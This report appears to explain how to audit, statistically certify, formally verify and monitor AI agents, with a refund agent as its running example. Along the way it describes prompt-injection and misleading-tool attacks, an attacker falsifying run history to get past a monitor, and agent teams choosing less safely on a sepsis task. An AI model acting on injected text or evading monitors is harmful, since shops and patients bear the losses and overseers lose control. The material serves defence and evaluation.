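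The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the suspected fault. The auditor needs the refund agent's list of permissions to find out that it can edit orders, and full access to the language model would not help. The auditor might need the model's internals to look for a hidden preference for customers who threaten bad reviews, but the AI company is unlikely to share those with one shop.

Brundage and colleagues developed these distinctions into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can justify:

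| Level | Typical duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, internal documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
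| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly trust the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that the system they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from greater demand for audits, but the proposal is unusually frank about what each level would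 miss.

Audits are estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. An audit of one refund agent should cost far less than an audit of a leading AI company. Even so, a shop that gains $100,000 a year from the agent could not sensibly pay $300,000 to audit it. A vendor with 100 such customers could divide that cost among them at $3,000 each, but every shop would still need to check its own permissions and staff procedures.

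### Teams of agents

A vendor may split refund handling among several agents, with one agent each for reading messages, looking up orders, applying the policy and making payments. If the auditor tests each agent separately, all four may pass even though the system as a whole pays the wrong people. For example, the policy agent might rely on the order agent to check the customer's identity, when the order agent has no instruction to do so.

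*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so no program could meet both goals.

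With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The test set contained 28 patients with sepsis, so the teams' programs missed about 16 or 17 more of them on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. The task forced a choice between cost and safety, and the teams' programs did spend less money, but the same model chose much less cautiously when it worked in a team.

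A second task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation while attracting many views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An auditor therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from its model's results alone, or from the same team's results on another task.

Much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams seems to have come from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they found. Across all five models, the single agents' advantage was 24 points, which shrank to 4 after statistical adjustment for those three behaviours. The link is a correlation, and it was much weaker for the news recommender.

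In experiments with different team designs, neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap, so a vendor's assurance that its agents check one another is weak evidence of safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the overall result and authorized to change any part of it. The auditor should find out which agent or person is responsible for the final payment, and test the team as a whole. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently in teams.

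### AI tools for auditors

Auditors increasingly use AI tools to invent hostile requests, search traces and draft reports. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors tested a conversational shopping agent with and without these tools. The average success rate of their attacks was 14.2% with the tools and 4.0% without them, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks when they had the tools.

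The tools' suggestions also sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next, and auditors often accepted the tools' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. If a tool misses a wrong refund, the person supervising the tool may miss it too. In interviews, four specialists in responsible AI asked for attacks they could repeat after a fix, evaluations of the auditing tools, and information about what an audit had covered.

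A tool that uses the same model as the agent may share its weaknesses. A message that tricks the refund agent into paying could trick the tool into approving the payment. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the possible effect on an internal audit. They assumed that 90% of the tool's misses shared a cause with the agent's, and that the audit team reported 60% of the faults it found. Under these assumptions, the audit would find and report about 6% of the faults the agent had missed in two of the four fault classes they considered and none in the other two, an average of 3%. Both results depend on assumptions, not measurements. For simple rules, the auditor can avoid shared weaknesses by using an ordinary program, such as one that adds up all payments on each order and flags any total above $200.

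Auditors can test a tool by planting known faults in a set of traces. A tool that flags 18 of 20 planted faults would be less impressive if it also flagged 300 of 1,000 sound traces. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish both rates together, because a tool that flags everything will find every fault. Planted faults tend to resemble faults that people already know about, so someone should also read a random sample of the traces that the tool passed.

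## Certifying a failure rate from test results

An audit may find no wrong payments in 50 ordinary requests, but the shop still won't know how often the agent will fail over a year. A statistical bound would give an upper limit for that rate. Researchers often call the bound and its conditions a statistical certificate, although it comes from a calculation and no certifier has to issue it.

### How to make a statistical certificate

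An evaluator would take five steps with the refund agent:

1. State the property, such as the shop's definition of a correct refund.
2. Define the test distribution, such as all the refund requests the shop received in the past year.
3. Draw cases from it at random, independently of each other, and run the agent once on each.
4. Count the failures.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence, usually 95%.

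*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such tests precisely. The first line of a program sets the confidence, the number of cases and the method of calculation. The next lines draw a random scenario from a network of related items and turn it into a request. The last line specifies the outcome to count. For the refund agent, the network might link products, purchase dates and reasons for return, and one draw might produce a lamp that was bought 20 days ago and arrived broken.

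The researchers used the language to test two small models that answer questions about driving scenes, with 200 simulated scenes per test. In one test, the model had to say whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. Qwen2-VL succeeded 78–88% of the time in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. When the question was whether to brake, the same model did better in rain (79–90%) than in clear weather (49–61%). A certificate therefore holds only for the distribution of cases used in the test, and results on a different distribution may be better or much worse.

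### When no test fails

Suppose the agent fails on a fraction p of requests. It handles one request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, an agent as bad as p would rarely produce a clean record. The evaluator therefore needs enough cases to satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
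|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If n tests are all clean, they support a limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact formula gives a limit of 5.8% for the shop's 50 clean requests. Lower confidence requires fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of certifying software that learns by trial and error, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

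The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%, which would also depend on what the shop knew before the test.

### When some tests fail

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on 1 request in 1,000, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests.

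The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, handles any number of failures. If the agent fails k times in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. With k = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure rule. The table shows how many tests support a 1% limit when some fail.

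| Failures | Tests needed | Observed failure rate | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 99.9% |

*CORE-RL* notes that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. An agent that passes 297 of 300 tests has an observed failure rate of 1%, but the upper bound on its true failure rate is about 2.6%. It would therefore meet a certificate's 99% pass-rate requirement if the requirement applied to the observed rate, but not if it applied to the bound.

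Before the test begins, the evaluator must decide how many failures to allow. Suppose the evaluator plans 299 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 with one failure allowed. An agent with a 1% failure rate can now pass under either rule, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Ten thousand refunds a month

If the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% limit allows an average of 100 wrong ones. At $40 each, that would be $4,000 a month. A 0.1% limit allows an average of 10 wrong refunds, or $400.

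Most of the cost of the test may be the time people spend checking results. If an employee needs five minutes for each refund, 299 checks take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. The shop could spread the longer test over time by checking 300 randomly chosen refunds a month while the agent is in use. Ten months without a failure would support a limit of 0.1%, but only if neither the agent nor the mix of requests had changed. If the vendor updated the agent every few weeks, the shop would have to restart the count each time.

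A failure rate also doesn't measure the size of each failure. A wrong refund of $5 counts the same as one of $190, so the shop may want a separate test for expensive orders.

### Twenty steps in a row

An agent certified as accurate on single steps can still fail often on long tasks. If its errors were independent, the four-step refund agent would get about 96% of refunds right at 99% accuracy per step. With 20 steps, it would get only about 82% right (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and about 1,800 of a month's 10,000 refunds would be wrong. To get 99% of these 20-step refunds right, it could fail on only about 1 step in 2,000.

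The evaluator can avoid this calculation by testing whole refunds. If the agent completes 299 refunds without a failure, the result supports a 1% limit on the failure rate per refund, regardless of how many steps each refund takes or whether errors in those steps are related.

Multiplication can also work in the shop's favour. Suppose a fraudster has to get past four checks, and each usually stops them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what tests of single stages can establish about a whole sequence. It concerns agents that might complete a dangerous task, so a "success" in its tests is the bad outcome, just as the fraudster's success is bad for the shop.

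The answer depends heavily on what a failed attempt erases. If each stage has a small probability p of success and the attacker can make B attempts, the chance of getting through all four stages is roughly:

- Bp⁴, if every failure sends the attacker back to the start
- (Bp)⁴/24, if the attacker keeps the progress already made.

The paper applies its method to a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four stages. It calculates how many attempts, each a single try at one stage, the record can cover while keeping the chance of completing the task at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If failure erases all progress, the record covers 169 attempts by a direct calculation and 185 by a computer-assisted one. If progress is kept, it covers only 10.

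The figure that applies to the refund agent could depend on its memory. If the agent keeps the note "identity confirmed" after refusing a claim, the fraudster can come back the next day and start at the second check. The shop could make such notes expire at the end of each conversation, but honest customers would then have to identify themselves again.

Multiplying the success rates from separate checks can give far too low a figure if the successes share a cause. Suppose one fraudster in ten knows a phrase that gets past all four checks, and the others never succeed. Separate tests would find a 10% success rate at each check, and multiplying the four rates gives 0.01%, but the true rate is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore require that the chance of success at each stage stay below its tested limit whatever happened at earlier stages. Their method also assumes, but does not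 check, that starting a test partway through a task is a fair substitute for reaching that point naturally. Both are strong assumptions about anyone who learns from refusals.

### Misleading tools

A statistical certificate can also show that an agent is unreliable. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) studied agents that choose tools from a large collection that outsiders can add to. A search program first narrowed 300 tools to the ten that best matched a request, and a language model then chose one.

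In each trial, another model added five misleading tools. One, for example, was labeled "[official]" and was described as booking meeting rooms, but it did nothing. After seeing which tool the agent had chosen, the model replaced its five tools with more persuasive ones. The agent passed the trial only if it chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. The researchers ran 200 trials from each of five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) and pooled the 1,000 results.

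Four small open models chose a suitable tool 71–77% of the time without misleading tools. With misleading tools added, the upper bound on their success rate was about 20% at 95% confidence, which means a failure rate of at least about 80%.

The strict pass rule accounts for part of that drop, since one bad choice in ten rounds was enough to fail. The fairer comparison uses a single round, where the bound for one model was 50%, still far below its 77% accuracy without misleading tools. Even when the researchers made sure that the ten tools always included a suitable one, the ten-round bound was only 43%.

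The figures come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the best current agents. They also matter little for a refund agent with three fixed tools, unless its vendor connects it to an open collection of tools, because its failure rate would then depend on what strangers have published there.

### Choosing between two agents

Showing that one agent is better than another takes far more tests than putting an upper bound on one agent's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%.

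Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, examined a similar problem: how to identify the best way for an agent to recover from a failure, such as trying again or checking its work. Their rule names a winner only if its lead in the tests exceeds a safety margin:

margin = 2 × √(ln(2a/δ) / 2n)

Here, a is the number of options, n is the number of runs of each, and δ is the permitted chance of naming a wrong winner. In simulations with known true success rates, the rule identified the best option 97.9% of the time when that option led by 40 percentage points and each option had 128 runs. When the lead was 6 points, the rule identified the best option less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs.

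With three options and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives a margin that is still about 14 points after 512 runs of each option and falls to 6 points only after about 2,660. The rule is cautious, so a sharper method would need fewer runs, but probably still hundreds. If two refund agents differ by only a few points, the shop may do better to choose based on price or the kinds of mistakes each agent makes.

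Knowing which option won also doesn't tell the shop how often it succeeds. Options that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce the same pattern of winners as options that succeed 20% and 10% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' tests of real models, repeated runs with one model agreed on the best option or options 85% of the time, although the selected options succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The options usually tied because they had all failed.

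### Cases that resemble each other

The formulas assume that each case adds new information. A tester who writes 12 refund requests and has a language model rephrase each one 25 times gets 300 messages, but an agent that mishandles one version of a request will probably mishandle similar versions.

The formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges also applies to each group of 25 versions. Kaur calculates that if the correlation between their results is only 0.1, a group counts as about 7.4 independent cases (25 / (1 + 24 × 0.1)), or 29% of its size. The tester's 300 messages would then count as about 88 cases, and a test with no failures would support an upper limit of about 3.3% on the failure rate instead of 1%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

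The tester could make up for the overlap by using about 1,000 such messages. Drawing 299 unrelated requests from the shop's records would be better, though someone would then have to work out the right answer to each.

Repeated runs of the same request don't count as new requests. Kaur points to a safety report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model answered each of 328 prompts five times and 4 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. These figures give a failure rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is what users experience.

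Chaudhary and colleagues require tools and judges that keep nothing from earlier runs and do not change during the test. If the refund agent's memory carries over between cases, the evaluator would have to erase its notes as well as reset the imitation shop before each case. Erasing the notes adds computing time but little human work.

### Failures the judge misses

If an automatic judge misses half of all wrong refunds, 299 clean verdicts support an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. The evaluator would need 598 clean verdicts to support a 1% limit. To learn how many failures the judge misses, the evaluator would first have to test it on known failures.

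False alarms make an agent look less reliable than it is. A judge that wrongly fails 3% of correct refunds would report about nine failures in 299 tests of a perfect agent. A person can review those nine quickly, but failures that a judge misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the cases it passed.

Yeon and colleagues compared their judge with people on 200 outcomes, and the two agreed on 186. Adjusting for cases the judge had wrongly passed lowered two of their 20% bounds to 18% and 15%. Errors of that size hardly affect a finding that agents fail most of the time, but they would make a 1% limit on failures meaningless, because the judge would be wrong several times as often as the agent. For a limit that low, the evaluator should take the amounts from the payment records and have a person check every decision, which would take the 25 hours estimated above.

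### Requests the test never drew

An agent with zero failures in a test could still fail at any rate in real use unless something links the test to that use. As Kaur explains, the agent may fail on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of its real work.

One possible link between the failure rates in testing and in use is a limit on how much the mix of requests can change. If no kind of request is more than three times as common in use as it was in the test distribution, a 1% limit on the failure rate in the test becomes a 3% limit in use. This limit is much less precise, and the shop can't apply it to kinds of requests that did not exist at the time of the test, such as claims about a new product.

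The usual remedy is to draw the cases from recent requests and repeat the test when the mix of requests changes. A shop that wants a separate 1% limit for each of five kinds of request needs 1,495 tests with no failures. Yeon and colleagues suggest a cheap check, after every change to the collection of tools, of whether suitable tools still reach the agent's shortlist. The evaluator repeats the full test only if the result has shifted by more than a set amount. The shop could similarly compare each month's requests with the ones it tested.

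### Customers who learn

A random sample of last year's requests can only include tricks that fraudsters used last year. Once a fraudster finds a message that works, others can copy it, and a failure that was very rare in the test may soon happen every day.

Yeon and colleagues' experiment shows how much an attacker's ability to adapt can affect the result. The upper bound on the agent's success rate was 37% when the model that wrote the misleading tools could not see the agent's previous choices, and 20% when it could. Against an attack that floods the shortlist with copies, a defence that removed near-identical tools raised the bound from 20% to 45%. The bound fell back to 24% when the attacking model took the defence into account.

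The shop can hire people to attack the agent and adapt as they go, but each case then costs much more. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has completed one trial, not a hundred. By the zero-failure rule, the shop would need 29 such campaigns without a successful attack to bound the success rate at 10%, and 299 to bound it at 1%. If each campaign takes a day, that is 29 or 299 days of expert work.

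The attackers also have to be good enough for their failure to be evidence that the model is safe. Kaur suggests checking this by trying the same procedure on a model with a known weakness. In one of Kaur's invented examples, the attackers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If they instead succeed against 85% of safe models, it is only 1.5 times as likely.

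Even then, the limit on the failure rate applies only to attackers like the ones the shop hired, whereas a payment limit in ordinary software does not depend on how good the attackers are. Some runtime filters come with a probability guarantee, and the shop should ask whether that guarantee also assumes that customers do not adapt.

### Testing until the agent passes

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. If its vendor can rerun the whole set with new cases up to ten times and report only a pass, that chance rises to about 40%. The vendor may do this without intending to deceive anyone, since it might change a line of the agent's instructions after each failure and believe that every version is better than the last.

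If the vendor declares in advance that it may make up to ten attempts, the evaluator can demand stronger evidence from each one. Allowing each attempt a 0.5% chance of error keeps the total chance at or below 5%. Each attempt must then pass 528 fresh held-out cases without a failure, instead of 299. The shop should ask for a list of all attempts, which takes almost no effort to keep if the vendor starts it before the first test.

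Some methods let the evaluator check the results at any time and stop when they are good enough. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses such a method, with bounds that are wider from the start to account for repeated checks. These bounds require more cases than a fixed-length test, but a stricter limit on the failure rate increases the number of cases in the same way for both.

### Failures too rare to count

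No reasonable number of tests can establish a very low failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that an evaluator would need about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion. An agent that processes 10,000 refunds a month would take 25,000 years to complete that many runs.

The same paper combines tests with proof to reduce the number of test cases needed. If engineers can prove that a program is correct on all inputs outside a region that accounts for a fraction w of use, the overall failure rate is w multiplied by the failure rate inside that region. The evaluator then has to test only that region, which takes about a fraction w of the original number of cases.

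Suppose an ordinary program handles 90% of the shop's refunds by fixed rules, and engineers prove that it applies them correctly. The language model handles the other 10%. To limit the overall failure rate to 0.1%, the evaluator needs to show that the model fails on at most 1% of the refunds it handles, which takes 299 tests without a failure instead of 2,995. The saving depends on what share of the refunds the program can handle.

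## Proving properties of an agent and enforcing its limits

If an engineer proves that the refund agent cannot exceed its $200 limit, nobody has to estimate how often it does. A proof covers every request the agent could receive, including requests that no tester has thought of. To write one, the engineer needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification, and a method of showing that the modelled system satisfies the specification. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim as

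E, M ⊨ P

where M is the system, P is the property, E is the environment, and ⊨ means "satisfies". For the refund agent, M could be the payment program and P the $200 limit. E would describe whatever the program deals with, such as the language model's proposals and the payment service. If the description of M or E is wrong, the proof can be correct and the real agent can still overpay.

A vendor that advertises a "formally verified" agent may not have a proof that the agent meets its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also uses "formal verification" for simulations that search for violations of an exact specification but may miss some. A buyer should ask whether the vendor used proof or simulation.

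### Two refund rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added words for time, such as "always" and "eventually". To write the payment limit in it, an engineer defines statements that are true or false at each moment. "Pay" means the program is sending a payment, and "small" means the payment is at most $200. The limit at one moment is "pay → small", where the arrow means "if … then". Putting "always" in front extends the rule to every moment.

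| Rule | In temporal logic | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment is at most $200 | always (pay → small) | One larger payment |
| Every payment is eventually logged | always (pay → eventually logged) | A payment whose log entry never comes |
| No payment without an earlier identity check | always (pay → checked earlier) | One payment before the check |

To set a limit on each order, the engineer would redefine "small" to mean that all payments on the order, including this one, total at most $200.

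The payment limit is a safety property, which means something bad must never happen. A runtime monitor can enforce it by blocking any payment that would break it. The logging rule is a liveness property, which means something good must eventually happen. A monitor can't catch a breach, because a missing log entry could always arrive later. The shop can make the rule enforceable by adding a deadline, such as one minute, or by requiring the log entry before the payment.

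### Model checking

If a rule fails in any state the model can reach, a model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

Suppose the payment program moves from "waiting" to "approved", "paid", "logged", and back to "waiting". The engineer adds that the program can restart at any time and return to "waiting". The checker would report that the logging rule fails and give the sequence approved, paid, restarted, waiting as a counterexample. An auditor might find the same fault by comparing payments with traces, but only after some payments had gone unlogged. The checker would find it before the first payment, provided the engineer had included restarts.

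The number of states can grow very fast. The total paid on one order, in cents, has 20,001 possible values from $0 to $200. Ten orders have about 10⁴³ combinations, too many to list. Engineers therefore check a single order and prove separately that orders do not affect one another.

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state, rather than only whether it can. Suppose the payment service times out after sending the money in 1% of refunds, and in 10% of those cases the agent pays again without checking. The chance of a double payment is then 0.1% per refund (0.01 × 0.1), so a month with 10,000 refunds would have about 10 double payments.

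If a language model decides whether to retry, nobody knows the 10% figure in advance. The checker can instead assume the worst choice at every step:

risk(s, k) = the largest value, over the permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, k − 1)

Here s is the current state, k is the number of steps left, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads to state s′. The risk is 1 in a bad state and 0 after a safe stop. If the agent may retry once, the worst case is that it always retries, and the risk of a double payment is 1%. That limit is ten times as high, but it holds whichever language model the vendor uses.

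### Why the language model resists proof

A language model is also a program, and engineers know exactly which calculations it performs, but its properties are hard to prove because it has billions of parameters, it accepts almost any text, and nobody has an exact specification of the right answer to a customer's story. According to Tuan and Sanyal, existing proofs about neural networks concern the robustness of a single network, not rules for a whole agent, such as never approving a loan above an applicant's debt limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls proofs of whole systems that contain a large language model currently impractical and recommends runtime checks to complement other evidence.

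### A small program in front of the payments

The problem becomes much easier if every payment has to pass through a small program that the language model cannot change. The program keeps a total of the payments for each order, starting at $0. When the language model proposes a payment, the program makes the payment only if the amount is positive and the new total would be at most $200.

The proof has two steps. First, the total starts within the limit. Second, if the total is within the limit before a proposal, it stays within it afterwards, because the program either rejects the payment and leaves the total unchanged or makes the payment after checking that the new total is within the limit. The total therefore never exceeds $200, no matter how many payments the language model proposes or why.

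Without the word "positive", the language model could propose −$150 and then $350, which would bring the recorded total to exactly $200. If the payment service ignored the negative amount, the shop would have paid $350.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied this kind of proof to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They represented the language model as a procedure with no body, which could return any permitted type of action. They proved that the framework reads files only inside one folder, calls only listed tools and stops after a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

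Moon and Varshney warn that the agent might still have another route to the outside world, such as a second key to the payment service, and that the mathematical model leaves out simultaneous events. If the agent handles two conversations about the same order at once, it could read a total of $0 in both and pay $150 in each. The shop would then lose $300, even though the proof was correct for requests handled one at a time.

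The specification can also rule nothing out. In one of the researchers' experiments, a language model wrote a rule about a record that the program never filled in, so nothing could break the rule, and it passed all three of their quality checks. A vendor could similarly prove that no entry in the payment list exceeds $200 for a program that never writes to the list. Besides the proof, the shop should therefore ask to see the program refuse a $201 payment.

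Companies can already buy monitors of this kind. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a gateway that checks each tool call against written policies, outside the agent's own code. AWS says the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits, but it covers only calls that pass through it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. The example requires refunds to be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but a proof that the gateway enforces the rule would not reveal it. The rule also checks each call separately, so two refunds of $400 on the same order would pass.

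Simple rules can cover much of what companies want from an agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that simple programs can enforce many of the exact security or safety requirements stated in benchmarks without making agents less useful. Most of the benchmarks it examined stated no exact requirements, and some requirements still needed a model's judgement.

### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

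Some harmful payments look normal on their own. A $90 refund may be wrong because nobody checked the customer's identity first, or because the card number came from a stranger's message. A monitor can catch these only if it keeps a history of the conversation.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules of this type, such as "a payment needs an earlier approval", on recorded runs from AgentDojo. This benchmark covers prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in text that an agent reads. At least one rule flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%, so blocking every flagged action would have stopped most legitimate requests.

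Much of the problem was that the recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that required approval fired at every risky action. The same rules might work much better where approvals are recorded, although the study could not measure this. A rule fired before the final harmful step in only 52.4% of successful attacks. In another 17.7%, the first warning came at that step, so a monitor would have had to stop the action immediately.

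Attackers can also falsify the history that a rule checks. One rule checked whether the recipient of a payment had appeared earlier in the run. An attacker who planted a single line of text could defeat the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting a recipient only from the lookup that produced it. The refund agent's monitor should likewise take the card number from the order record and never from the conversation.

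Another system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions while the language model writes its tool calls. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that it complied perfectly with its rules on retail and airline benchmarks. Its rules can refer only to results that tools have already returned, according to *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). A rule could therefore require an identity check before a payment, but could not depend on whether the payment will succeed.

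### CaMeL: separating commands from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. A "privileged" language model reads only the trusted command and writes a plan as a short program. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules before every tool call.

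A message containing "the manager has approved $190" therefore can't add a payment to the plan. It can still change a value that the plan uses, so the interpreter checks the values too. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks.

CaMeL assumes that the user's command is trustworthy, but a refund agent has to guard against its users, who are the shop's customers. The shop would therefore have to supply the plan, such as "find the order, check the date, and pay the card that bought it". A fixed plan would suit routine refunds better than unusual complaints.

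The restrictions can also block harmless tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26, and the other 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. The researchers did not run the same model without CaMeL, so the results do not show how many tasks it would have completed unprotected. But if a shop's system blocked over a quarter of harmless tasks, its employees would have a lot of extra work.

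CaMeLoT model-checks each plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a set of states, tests them against rules in temporal logic, and sends any counterexample back to the language model so that it can repair the plan. Its developers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. In one, the agent opened an incident ticket and never resolved it or passed it on. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The developers expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express.

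Checking a plan in advance avoids starting one that would later fail. But CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules, because some depend on facts that are available only while the agent runs, such as who can currently read a file. CaMeL's plans also use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features of that language make advance analysis difficult. CaMeLoT treats doubtful values as untrusted, which is cautious but blocks some safe plans.

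### Combining uncertain checks

Some rules depend on a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose the refund agent is about to send a courier a file that combines a customer's letter with an order note. There is a 90% chance that the letter contains private data, a 10% chance that the tool for removing such data fails, and a 20% chance that the note contains private data.

If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 27.2%. The letter would leak with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that the letter or the note leaks would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool may fail precisely on letters that contain private data, which raises the letter's probability of leaking to 0.1. If the letter and the note also never leak together, the total is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would block sending the file under the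 second calculation but allow it under the first.

These numbers come from an example in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026). Their method finds an upper limit on the risk that holds however the errors are related. Calculating this limit exactly soon becomes too slow, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. They therefore use a faster approximation that may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it.

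In a test on computer commands with a risk limit of 50%, the researchers' monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. A method that assumed independence blocked 70% of them. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and left out complex tasks, so the test shows that the approximation is accurate but doesn't show whether it stops leaks in real use.

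The average delay ranged from 221 to 1,927 milliseconds across three sets of tasks, and a customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice it. Long tasks are a bigger problem, because the calculated limit can approach 100% as uncertain facts accumulate, and the monitor would then block almost everything. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the detectors fail. This is doubtful for a fake-photo detector, since fraudsters can keep trying new fakes.

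### One certificate for many language models

A vendor that replaces its language model every few months needs a guarantee that still holds after each change. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter that lists the permitted actions in each state. The filter comes with a limit on the chance of irreversible harm during a task. This limit holds for every controller (a language model or other decision-maker) that the filter admits.

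An engineer chooses a few facts to describe each state, such as whether the agent has confirmation, and lists the possible results of each action. Logs of earlier runs provide estimates of their probabilities. The calculation is the worst-case one used in probabilistic model checking, except that it also assumes the worst probabilities compatible with the logs at the chosen confidence level.

Baheri and Wei built a filter from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that handled files. They used it with that agent and with three small language models, each at two randomness settings, in 1,050 runs. The worst controller caused harm in 84.7% of its runs without the filter, but no controller caused harm with it. At the lower randomness setting, the largest model completed 55.3% of its tasks both with and without the filter. A smaller model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% because, when the filter blocked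 a premature action, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

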